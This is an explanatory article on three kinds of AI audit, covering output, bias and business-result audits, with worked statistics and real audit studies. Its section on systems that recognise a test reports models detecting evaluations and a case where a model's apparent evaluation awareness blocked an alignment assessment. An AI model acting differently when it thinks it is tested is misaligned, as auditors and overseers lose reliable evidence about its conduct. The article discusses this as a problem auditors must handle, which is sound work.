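# Three kinds of AI audit: output performance, unintended bias and business results

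## What an AI audit is and the three questions it can ask

An AI audit is an examination of an artificial intelligence system by someone who did not build it. The auditor compares evidence about the system with a standard and reports whether the system meets it. The system may be a program that ranks job applicants, a model that predicts which patients need extra care, or a chatbot that answers customers. Some audits are voluntary, and others are required by law. New York City lets employers use automated hiring tools only if the tools have had an independent bias audit within the past year, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to have an independent audit every year.

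Auditors can hold a system to different standards. They may ask whether it produces the outputs its designers intended, whether it unintentionally disadvantages some groups of people, or whether it delivers the result an organisation adopted it for. Each question needs its own evidence, and a reader who learns only that a system "passed an audit" cannot know which question the auditor answered.

### The parts of an audit

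*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) is a handbook from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for auditors in any industry. It describes an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which the auditor gathers objective evidence and judges how far it fulfils the audit criteria. Accountants use a similar description. *The five elements*, guidance from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), starts with three parties: the practitioner, the party responsible for what the practitioner examines, and the users who will rely on the report. The other elements are a subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report.

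An AI audit has an object, a criterion, evidence, an auditor and a reported conclusion. In an invented example, a lender buys a tool that reads loan applications and recommends whether to approve them. The tool is the object. One criterion could be that at least 94 of every 100 borrowers the tool approves keep up their payments for a year. "The tool should be accurate" is too vague to be a criterion, because two honest auditors could disagree about whether the tool meets it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) requires criteria that let the auditor form an unambiguous opinion from evidence the auditor can obtain. The criterion must also exist before the audit starts, since anyone who chooses the threshold after seeing the results can choose one that the tool meets.

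The evidence available to an auditor depends on what the lender kept. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines "auditability" as a system's capacity to undergo independent assessment, which depends on things like documentation, logs and traceable data. If a lender threw away last year's applications, its tool is less auditable, even if it works well.

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) adds a purpose to the list, defining an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with accountability as its aim. Its survey therefore leaves out papers that studied fairness in the abstract or tested a model the researchers had built just for the study. Its definition of independence is fairly loose, since an auditor may work for the same company as the engineers as long as the two are operationally separate. Others define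 independence more strictly.

An AI audit requires more than testing the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls any measurement of a system's properties an "evaluation" and the checking of a specific claim a "verification". An audit may include both, but its purpose is assurance, which means giving other people grounds to rely on the finding. If the vendor's engineers run the loan tool on last year's applications and note the error rate, they have evaluated it. The same run becomes audit evidence once an auditor compares the result with a criterion and reports to someone who has a decision to make. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-analysis software, likewise argues that even a thorough performance analysis does not complete an audit.

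Monitoring has no end point, and a dashboard can track approval rates every day without anyone drawing a conclusion from it. Audits produce conclusions, but these can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as developers change the model and users change their habits. They want each report to state the assumptions it depends on, and automated monitoring to show when those assumptions no longer hold.

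The line between an audit and an impact assessment is less settled. Lam and colleagues say an audit ends in a determination, such as pass or fail, while a risk or impact assessment produces something open-ended, such as a ranked list of risks. But Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, count risk assessments as a type of audit. The narrower usage seems better here, because someone who reads a list of the loan tool's risks still doesn't know whether the tool is good enough to use.

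Much of what is called AI auditing does not meet these tests. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on "system integration audits" of AI, found that most of these audits lacked an external, independent auditor and that their criteria varied widely. More than 66% were concepts or proposals. The review concludes that they resemble evaluations more than formal audits.

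### Two traditions behind one word

The older tradition of auditing is financial. "Audit" comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, and in Roman times it meant the official examination of accounts that people gave aloud. The modern profession dates from 1844, when the British Parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act, which required company directors to issue audited financial statements to investors. A financial auditor vouches for something to people who cannot check it themselves, and the profession distinguishes levels of assurance. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022) calls an engagement on past financial information an "audit" only if it gives reasonable assurance, and a "review" if it gives the weaker, limited assurance.

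Since the 1980s, financial auditors have examined the processes behind past transactions as well as the transactions themselves. The Business of Government, in a report on auditing machine learning, explains that an organisation with poor quality controls may get good outputs by chance and still run a high risk of error. An accountant who audits the loan tool will therefore want to see the lender's written policy, records of who approved each change to the model, and some evidence that staff followed the rules.

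The other tradition began with civil rights. According to *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021), American civic organisations worked with researchers in the 1940s and 1950s to document racial discrimination, at a time when no statute forbade it and information was their main means of influence. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large studies in which real people went looking for homes. The studies showed widespread discrimination against Black tenants and buyers. However carefully researchers match two human testers, the pair will differ in more ways than race, so researchers moved to written applications from fictitious people. In the best-known example, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent four résumés in response to each of more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements and varied the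 names. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to bring a call back.

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed applying this kind of study to internet platforms. They distinguished it from financial auditing. They also noted that the housing studies estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, whereas an algorithm audit would usually examine one particular platform. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in a survey also titled *Auditing Algorithms*, define the method as repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output to draw conclusions about its workings and possible effects. Vecchione and colleagues found that people were already using the term more broadly, for almost any empirical study of an algorithm, including studies that involved no experiment and did not examine discrimination.

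So a researcher and an accountant can both agree to "audit the loan tool" and do entirely different work. The researcher submits pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and counts the approvals, while the accountant reads files and interviews staff. ForHumanity wants AI auditing to follow the financial model. Its *Taxonomy* calls the researcher's work an audit "with a small 'a'" and complains that loose use of the word has confused the public. That complaint is fair, but the group's claim to the word is weaker, because social scientists have used it in their own sense for half a century. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses both senses in a single discussion, first for experiments that look for discrimination and then for formal assurance that an algorithm is legal, ethical and safe.

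Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use "audit" only for a check on outcomes, mostly after deployment, and "assurance" for a broader examination that also covers processes and continues throughout the system's life. In the accountants' framework, an audit is the more demanding kind of assurance engagement. Because the terms differ, anyone comparing two audit reports has to look at what each auditor did rather than what the work is called.

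### Output, bias and enterprise audits

An output audit tests whether a system's outputs meet a stated performance standard. A bias audit tests whether the system treats or affects groups of people differently in ways that nobody intended or can justify. An enterprise audit tests whether the system delivers the business or organisational result it was adopted for. The table applies all three to the lender's tool.

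| | Output audit | Bias audit | Enterprise audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the tool pick out borrowers who will repay? | Does the tool disadvantage some groups without justification? | Is the lender better off for having the tool? |
| Criterion | At least 94 of every 100 approved borrowers keep up their payments for a year | No group's approval rate falls below four-fifths of the highest group's, unless the lender can justify the gap | The tool cuts the cost of handling an application by at least $20, with no rise in loan losses |
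| Typical evidence | The tool's recommendations beside actual repayment records | Approval rates by group; pairs of applications identical except for the name | Costs and losses at branches with the tool and at similar branches without it |
| Typical user of the result | The team that runs the tool; the lender's risk managers | Regulators, applicants, the lender's lawyers | The board and the finance director |

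Suppose that in one quarter the tool handles 1,000 applications, 600 from group A and 400 from group B, and approves 360 from group A and 180 from group B. A year later, 513 of the 540 borrowers (95%) have kept up their payments, so the tool meets its output criterion. But the lender will never learn how many of the 460 people it turned away would also have repaid.

The selection rate, the share of a group that gets a loan, is 60% for group A and 45% for group B. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny, so the bias auditor has to ask the lender what justifies the gap.

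The cost of handling an application fell from $80 to $55 at the branches with the tool. At the comparison branches, which didn't have the tool, it fell from $80 to $60 over the same months, because the lender had introduced an online form everywhere. If the two groups of branches are alike, the tool accounts for about $5 of the saving, less than the $20 the lender wanted.

An auditor who looks for bias that "nobody intended" by comparing approval rates learns nothing about anyone's motives. The opening example in Sandvig and colleagues was deliberate. American Airlines ran the SABRE reservation system, which travel agents across the United States used, and set its display rules to favour the airline's own flights. The first flight on the screen was often an American one that was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The company's president told Congress that this preferential display,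 and the market share it brought, was the competitive reason for having created the system, so SABRE was working well by the company's own business standard. Counting which flights came up first would have revealed the bias, but it took testimony to establish that the company intended it.

Of the three, the enterprise audit may sound least like an audit and most like ordinary management. It does fit the general definition. ISO lists, among the criteria that auditors may use, an organisation's own policies and its plans for achieving specific results, alongside laws and published standards. A lender's business case can serve, then, provided that the lender wrote it down before the results came in. (Certifying that a company has a sound management system for AI is a different exercise.)

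These three names are not standard. "Bias audit" comes closest because New York City's hiring law uses the term, though in a narrower sense than the one defined above. Many engineers would call an output audit a performance evaluation, and "enterprise audit" is just a convenient label.

### Other ways of dividing audits

Other writers classify audits differently, and most of their categories cut across these three. Kim and colleagues use governance researcher Jakob Mökander's distinction between technology-oriented audits, which examine a system's properties and capabilities, and process audits, which examine its provider's governance and quality management. This is close to the split between the researcher and the accountant. It draws attention to whether a good result is likely to last, which a list of questions about results can obscure. Either approach could address any of the three questions.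 For example, an output auditor could test the loan tool directly or check how well the lender tests it.

Bringas Colmenarejo, Buijsman and Ruggieri, in *Auditing AI*, repeat a division of audits by what the auditor examines. A code audit reviews the source code, and an impact audit investigates the type, severity and prevalence of the effects of a system's outputs. A functionality audit examines the rationale behind the system's decisions rather than whether the system works. The loan table doesn't cover that rationale. A tool could approve the right people for reasons no loan officer would accept, and audits of output performance, unintended bias and business results might all miss it. The impact audit is the closest of these to an enterprise audit, but it would cover harm to applicants as well as savings to the lender.

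Birhane and colleagues sorted 341 academic papers, most of them audits, partly by what they examined. Some examined products, models or algorithms, and others datasets. A third group, called ecosystem audits, examined the communities around a system. One of these studies ran workshops with front-line child-welfare workers and with families affected by the algorithms. Such people may have complaints that existing criteria don't cover.

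Hartmann and colleagues, writing about European law, name five types of audit: algorithmic risk assessments, conformity assessments, audits by researchers and civil society, regulatory inspection and certification, and sociotechnical audits, which study a system together with the people and institutions around it. These types differ mostly in who does the audit and with what authority. That matters a great deal for how far to believe the result, and the distinction between output, bias and enterprise audits doesn't capture it. The same paper mentions audits of robustness, explainability, security and privacy. Robustness can be included in an output criterion, but security and privacy mostly cannot. For example, the loan tool could satisfy every cell of the table and still leak its applicants' bank statements.

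The largest omission concerns the most capable general-purpose models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of the companies that develop these models to cover deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks, along with unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Of these, only unintended behaviour overlaps much with an output audit. Their auditors would also examine the whole company, including models it uses internally and never releases, because a system can do harm without being released. Their scheme does not cover a lender that only buys and uses a tool. But they say that if the tool runs on one of these models, an audit of the lender is fully credible only once somebody has audited the model.

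## How to audit outputs against intended performance

An output audit starts by establishing what the system is meant to do. Suppose the lender buys a second tool, which flags loan applications containing forged documents. The vendor claims that it "detects document fraud", but doesn't say whether it can read a phone photograph of a payslip, or whether a flag sends the application to an investigator or straight to refusal. The auditor has to settle these points with the lender first, because the use decides which errors matter. A false alarm wastes ten minutes of an investigator's time if a person checks every flag, but it means an honest applicant is refused a loan if nobody does.

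The next step is to turn the claim into a criterion with a threshold. In this example, the lender requires that the tool flag at least 75% of forged applications and that at least 25% of its flags be right. The US standards agency NIST wants organisations to build their own tests in this way. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method that starts from an organisation's own objectives instead of using the same test for everyone.

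Sometimes the intended performance is too vague to measure, as when a lender wants its customer chatbot to be "helpful". The auditor can collect fifty of the chatbot's real answers and ask several managers to sort them into acceptable and unacceptable. The auditor can usually write down the rule behind the answers they agree on, but disagreement means the lender hasn't decided what it wants. The auditor should report that rather than choose a standard on the lender's behalf.

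### The sample and the right answers

The sample should come from real use, so here the auditor picks 1,000 applications at random from all those in the past three months. The vendor's own test set is a poor substitute because its scans may be cleaner than those customers send, and the developers may have trained the tool on some of the same cases. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that NIST now runs a testing programme on datasets that developers cannot see, to reduce this second risk.

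The auditor then needs ground truth, the accepted correct answer for each case. Investigators examine all 1,000 applications without knowing which ones the tool flagged, so that the flags can't influence their judgment. This is expensive, but examining only the flagged applications would show how many flags were right without revealing any forgeries the tool had missed.

### Four measures of performance

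Say the investigators find 50 forged applications among the 1,000. Setting their findings beside the tool's flags gives four counts.

| | Tool flags it | Tool passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Genuine | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of forged applications that the tool flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of genuine applications that it passes (855 of 950, or 90%). Precision is the share of flagged applications that are forged (40 of 135, or about 30%). Accuracy is the share of all applications that the tool gets right (895 of 1,000, or 89.5%).

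A tool that never flagged anything would be useless, but it would score 95% for accuracy because it would be right about all 950 genuine applications. When the thing a system looks for is rare, accuracy mostly measures how well the system handles ordinary cases, so a vendor who quotes only accuracy hasn't told the lender how well the tool detects forgeries. Precision is low despite a specificity of 90% because there are 19 genuine applications for every forged one. Wrongly flagging 10% of the genuine applications produces 95 false alarms, and there are only 50 forgeries to find.

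Most tools of this kind produce a score and flag anything that scores above a chosen cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more forgeries but raises more false alarms. The auditor should therefore test the tool at the cut-off the lender uses and state that cut-off in the report.

### How much a sample can support

Another 1,000 applications would give slightly different figures. Suppose an auditor checks 400 outputs from some system and finds 20 errors. The observed error rate is 5%, but the true rate across all outputs could be somewhat lower or higher. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for it. If many auditors each drew a sample and calculated an interval, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. For an observed rate p in n cases, the Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is

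(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.05 and n = 400 it runs from about 3.3% to 7.6%. Halving its width would take roughly four times as many cases.

An auditor who finds no errors in a sample of 300 outputs still can't rule out a true error rate near 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 independent cases would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. For a system that handles a million cases a year, a 1% error rate would mean 10,000 errors.

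Only 50 of the 1,000 applications were forged, so the forgery tool's sensitivity of 80% is estimated from 50 cases, and its interval runs from about 67% to 89%. The interval for precision runs from about 23% to 38%. Both intervals include values below the lender's thresholds, which are 75% for sensitivity and 25% for precision. The tool therefore passes if the observed figures must meet the thresholds but fails if the lower ends of the intervals must. The auditor and the lender must choose between these rules before they see the data. The original loan tool's 95% repayment rate met the criterion for that quarter, but the data are compatible with a rate as low as 92.8% among future borrowers, below the required 94%.

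Language models need more care, because test questions differ in difficulty and a model may answer the same question differently on different days. In February 2026, NIST reported that statistical models that account for this variation often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, based on results from 22 language models. No statistical interval accounts for sampling from the wrong population or for investigators' mistakes, and these can easily distort the results more than chance in sampling does.

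### Drift

Performance can change after the audit, which engineers call drift. Forgers may start using image generators, or the vendor may release a new version. Drift can also happen when forgeries become rarer, even if the tool and the forgers' methods stay the same. Suppose only 10 of the next 1,000 applications are forged. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the tool catches 8 of them and raises 99 false alarms. Its precision falls from 30% to about 7%, far below the lender's threshold.

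The lender can watch for drift by checking a fresh sample every month, as long as it doesn't react to noise. If the true error rate stays at 5%, a monthly sample of 400 will contain 20 errors on average, but the count will vary by chance between about 12 and 28 in most months. A single month with 26 errors therefore means little, though three in a row would be a good reason to investigate.

Ground truth often arrives too late to catch drift early. Loan repayment takes a year to observe, so a lender that waited for it would learn about drift a year after it began. In the meantime, staff can track measures such as applicants' incomes, the types of file they send and the share of applications the tool flags. A jump in one of these shows that something has changed, though performance may still be fine. A new model version or loan product should lead to a fresh audit in any case.

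### Grading generated text

The lender's chatbot is harder to audit than a check for forged payslips, where each payslip is either forged or not. A customer's question about early repayment has many acceptable answers, so comparing the chatbot's wording with a model answer would mark good replies as wrong. Auditors instead use a rubric, which is a list of specific things to check. For this question, they might check whether the reply gives the correct fee, explains how to request a settlement figure and avoids promising anything that isn't in the contract. They also have to decide how to combine the items, so that a polite, complete reply with the wrong fee doesn't pass just because it scored well on everything else.

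At least two graders should mark some of the same answers independently, to check that people can apply the rubric consistently. Raw agreement can overstate consistency, because two graders who each accept 90% of answers would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible above chance. If the graders agree on 88% of answers, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. A kappa that low usually means the rubric needs rewriting, and until then the "ground truth" depends on who marked the answers.

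Human grading is slow, so many developers have a second language model do it. An AI grader also makes mistakes, and they don't necessarily cancel out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones (its specificity). If half the chatbot's answers are correct, this grader correctly accepts 45% of all answers and wrongly accepts another 15%, so the chatbot appears to score 60%. If 90% of its answers are correct, it appears to score 84%. With this grader, the measured score is too high when the chatbot's true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above.

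If the auditor knows the grader's error rates, there is a simple correction:

true score = (raw score + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A raw score of 60% becomes (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50%, which is the correct figure. The error rates have to come from answers that both people and the AI grader have marked, and this limits how precise the result can be. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, 200 human-marked answers, half of them correct, leave a margin of about nine points either side of that 50%, however many answers the AI grader marks. Bringing the margin down to three points would take about 1,800 human-marked answers, so an AI grader saves labour, but much less than its speed suggests.

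The correction also depends on having a decent grader. The formula's denominator, 0.6 in the example, approaches zero as the grader approaches guesswork, and dividing by it then magnifies small errors in the estimates. In a bad case reported by Fiedler (2026) in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, an AI grader marking biology questions from a standard test scored 0.38 on this measure for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Developers often estimate a grader's error rates once and reuse them for every model they compare. In this case, doing so produced a confident but wrong result about which model was better. An auditor should therefore recheck the AI grader against human graders whenever the vendor changes the model behind the chatbot, even if the AI grader is unchanged.

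An AI grader doesn't always give the same verdict when it repeats a comparison. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) had the model Claude Opus 4.5 judge the same set of comparisons three times, and all three runs picked the same winner in 76.3% of cases.

### Agents that succeed only sometimes

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Small differences early on can change its later steps, so the same agent may complete a task on one run and fail it on the next.

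In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary when the same test is repeated. They gave three openly available models 500 software-repair tasks and used automated tests to check whether each repair worked. They ran each of twelve configurations ten times. The best and worst runs of a configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero did not remove the variation, partly because the computers that run the models introduce small differences. If a developer reports a gain of two or three points from single runs, the gain may be due to chance.

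The average also doesn't show how often an agent can repeat a success. One of their configurations solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% figure is more useful if somebody checks the work and can order another try, and the 15.5% figure is more useful if the agent has to do the same job every day without supervision. Their strongest model was steadier, so better agents may vary less. But Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

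An agent with a stable overall score can still be unreliable on individual problems. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on the same test, and the agent scored about 67 out of 100 each time, with a standard deviation below one point. But it passed only 15 of the 32 test points behind that score every time. It failed one every time and passed the other 16 only sometimes.

Auditors should run each task several times and report the spread. They should not treat five runs on 80 tasks as 400 separate cases, because runs on the same task resemble each other and the confidence interval would be too narrow. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) also excludes runs that failed because a server died or the account ran out of credit, so that the score reflects only the agent. That is reasonable for comparing agents, but an audit of the lender's service should count these failures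 separately, because customers will experience the outages too.

Rabanser and colleagues add that success rates treat all failures alike, so misformatting a date counts the same as deleting a customer's records. They measure how serious violations are but leave that figure out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide rare catastrophes. The lender could similarly set a separate criterion, such as no unauthorised payments in 3,000 test runs. By the arithmetic above, an agent that met it could still make unauthorised payments in about one in a thousand runs.

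### Systems that recognise a test

An audit relies on the system behaving the same way in tests as in real use. Large language models can often tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and others from real use, and asked them which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families tested, the newest model scored highest.

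A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted or act on it. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment, mostly when the scenario was odd. Evidence on whether such suspicions change behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers added or removed a model's thoughts about being tested. This changed how often the model took covert actions in one experiment, but had at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models in another.

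The risk is probably modest for the lender's chatbot, since a model has little reason to quote a different repayment fee in a test. It is more serious when the audit concerns conduct, such as whether an agent respects limits on what it may do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Auditors can partly address this by building tests from real customer conversations and comparing the results with a sample of live traffic. If the system does noticeably better in the test, the live figure is more reliable.

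### When the right answer is missing

Some outputs, such as a summary of a long phone call, have no ground truth. The auditor can still check the parts that have an answer, such as whether every figure in the summary occurs in the recording, and ask several experts to judge the rest. The auditor can also make the same request in different words. For example, "end my plan" and "cancel my subscription", a pair of requests from Rabanser and colleagues, should produce the same result. If the results differ, at least one is probably wrong, though matching results could still both be wrong. Some organisations instead measure something easier, such as a missed first payment in place of default, but a proxy target like that has its own problems.

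A lender sees whether applicants repay only if it approves them. It knows that 513 of the borrowers the original tool approved kept up their payments, but it doesn't know the tool's sensitivity, which is the share of all good borrowers that the tool approved. If 20% of the 460 rejected applicants would have repaid, the tool missed 92 good borrowers, and its sensitivity is 513 out of 605, or 85%. If 80% would have repaid, it missed 368, and its sensitivity is only 58%. The lender can't tell from its records which estimate is closer. The most direct remedy is to approve a small random sample of the applicants the tool would refuse and see whether they repay. This costs money in bad loans, so lenders may prefer to look up how rejected applicants repaid other lenders, although the people who found credit elsewhere are probably the better risks.

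A system can also be right for bad reasons. Suppose most of the forgeries in the forgery tool's training data came through one branch with an old scanner, and the tool learned to recognise the scanner's grey streaks. The tool will score well on any sample of real applications as long as forgers keep using that branch, but it will stop working when the branch replaces the scanner. Outcome data can't reveal this in advance, so the auditor has to test for it, for instance by adding streaks to genuine documents and seeing whether the tool flags them. Asking a language model to explain itself is a weaker check, because its written reasoning may leave out what produced the answer.

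### How banks validate their models

Banks have long done a version of this work, which they call model validation. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued SR 11-7, the main US guidance for the next 15 years. On 17 April 2026 these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models.

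The new guidance divides validation into three components. A review of conceptual soundness covers the model's design, assumptions and choice of data, where a validator might find the scanner problem. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened, often by back-testing, which means running the model on past cases whose results the bank already knows. If results stay outside the bank's own performance thresholds, the agencies suggest adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change. The frequency of monitoring depends on how much the bank relies on the model and how quickly new data arrive.

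Validation generally comes before first use. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it, in which case the agencies describe limiting its use or monitoring it more closely as sound practice. The agencies apply the same principles to vendors' models, even though the bank may never see the code or training data. Banks also use "audit" more narrowly. Under the guidance, internal auditors check whether the people responsible for validation did it rigorously, and generally don't repeat it themselves.

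The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. If the lender were a large bank and its two screening tools were ordinary statistical models, the guidance would cover those tools but not the chatbot. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old framework did not suit language models but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. It argues that examiners will still ask banks how they test and monitor such systems.

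Part of that gap has since closed. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the group representing state bank regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examining banks' AI in September 2026. In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, with components on performance monitoring and testing. It suggests matching the strength of a bank's controls to the damage a failure could do, however sophisticated the technology is. In one of its examples, a simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

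## What output audits of real systems have found

Broadcasters, testing firms, regulators and hospital researchers have examined the outputs of AI systems already in use. Some tested a product against its maker's claims, and others against a standard they chose.

### AI assistants answering news questions

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated a BBC-led study of how well AI assistants answer questions about the news. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions such as "Can Trump run for a third term?" in 14 languages. Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* reports that the broadcasters used the free consumer versions and that the core sample contained 2,709 answers. Journalists graded the answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising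 and the separation of opinion from fact. They didn't know which assistant had written each answer, according to *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) by DW, a German broadcaster that took part in the study.

EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as a missing or wrong attribution, affected 31% of answers, and major inaccuracies affected 20%. Some inaccuracies were outdated facts, such as an answer that named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over.

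The EBU describes all 45% as misrepresenting the news, which is an overstatement because an answer could get every fact right and still fail for lack of a proper attribution. ASIS International reports that the figure rises to 81% if minor problems are counted too. The failure rate for the same answers is therefore 20%, 45% or 81%, depending on the criterion.

The assistants also differed so much that the 45% average describes none of them well. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the sample, the other three averaged about 35%.

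The choice of questions also matters. DW found significant issues in 53% of the answers to its own questions, against 45% overall. The broadcasters also had a stake in the outcome, since assistants draw on their journalism and compete for their audience, and the EBU published the results while pressing regulators to act. Graders didn't see the assistants' names, which prevented them from favouring one product over another but couldn't prevent them from grading all four harshly.

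The headline figures also have no baseline, such as how a search engine or a hurried journalist would have scored on the same questions. In a smaller test in 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. This doesn't contradict the EBU's result, because a chatbot can reject a false premise and still cite the wrong newspaper.

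Answers improved between the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, and the EBU's in October. ASIS International reports that 51% of answers had significant issues in the first study, which asked BBC-specific questions, compared with 37% in the comparable part of the second. The EBU said it wanted to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still relying on the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Some of the evidence was about a year old by then, such as the answer about Scholz from around June 2025, and the companies had since released newer models.

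The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has since tried a design that deals with part of this problem. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. They compared the answers with their own benchmark answers, which they published along with the questions. Unlike a test that asks each question once, this design could measure consistency, one of their five criteria, which required a chatbot to give materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings.

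The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive political topics. But some presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. Such mistakes could mislead someone about a benefit or a voting rule. In one case, a model abandoned a coherent answer.

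This is probably the better design for tracking a product that changes often. But it covers a narrow range, because every day it repeats the same 22 questions that Full Fact chose.

### Outside testers in Singapore

News organisations can test a public chatbot without permission, but testing a bank's internal assistant requires the bank's cooperation. In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched a pilot to arrange such cooperation. It paired 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), each application had to be in use or intended for use, and its tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed it. The tester had to test the whole application, not only the language model inside it.

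Each organisation decided which risks mattered most, so the criteria varied. One measure for Changi Airport's visitor chatbot was the share of refused requests that it should have answered. Standard Chartered, a bank, had a tool that drafted emails to wealthy clients, and its tester measured how often the drafts included invented facts or contradicted real ones. Standard benchmarks were little use for such tests because no public dataset contains the right answers to questions about a company's internal documents. Most organisations also had few suitable past cases, so testers often had to make up realistic ones. One firm tested an anti-money-laundering assistant by taking 100 ordinary queries, removing some values and inserting wrong numbers.

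AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) provides the most detailed medical example. Changi General Hospital used a version of the language model Claude to build a tool that summarised reports of colonoscopies and tissue samples. The tool also recommended when each patient should have the next examination, following American guidelines. The hospital hoped eventually to use it without staff checking every summary.

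The testing firm SoftServe ran the tool on about 100 anonymised past reports and compared the output with answers from medical experts. It checked eight facts, such as the number and size of the polyps, separately from the recommendation. This showed that the tool sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. Under the guidelines, a patient should have another colonoscopy in three years if they had either five small adenomas (a type of polyp) or a single one of at least 10 millimetres. If a patient had both, a tool that misread the size of the large adenoma would still get the interval right. If the patient had only the large one, the same mistake could delay the next examination by years.

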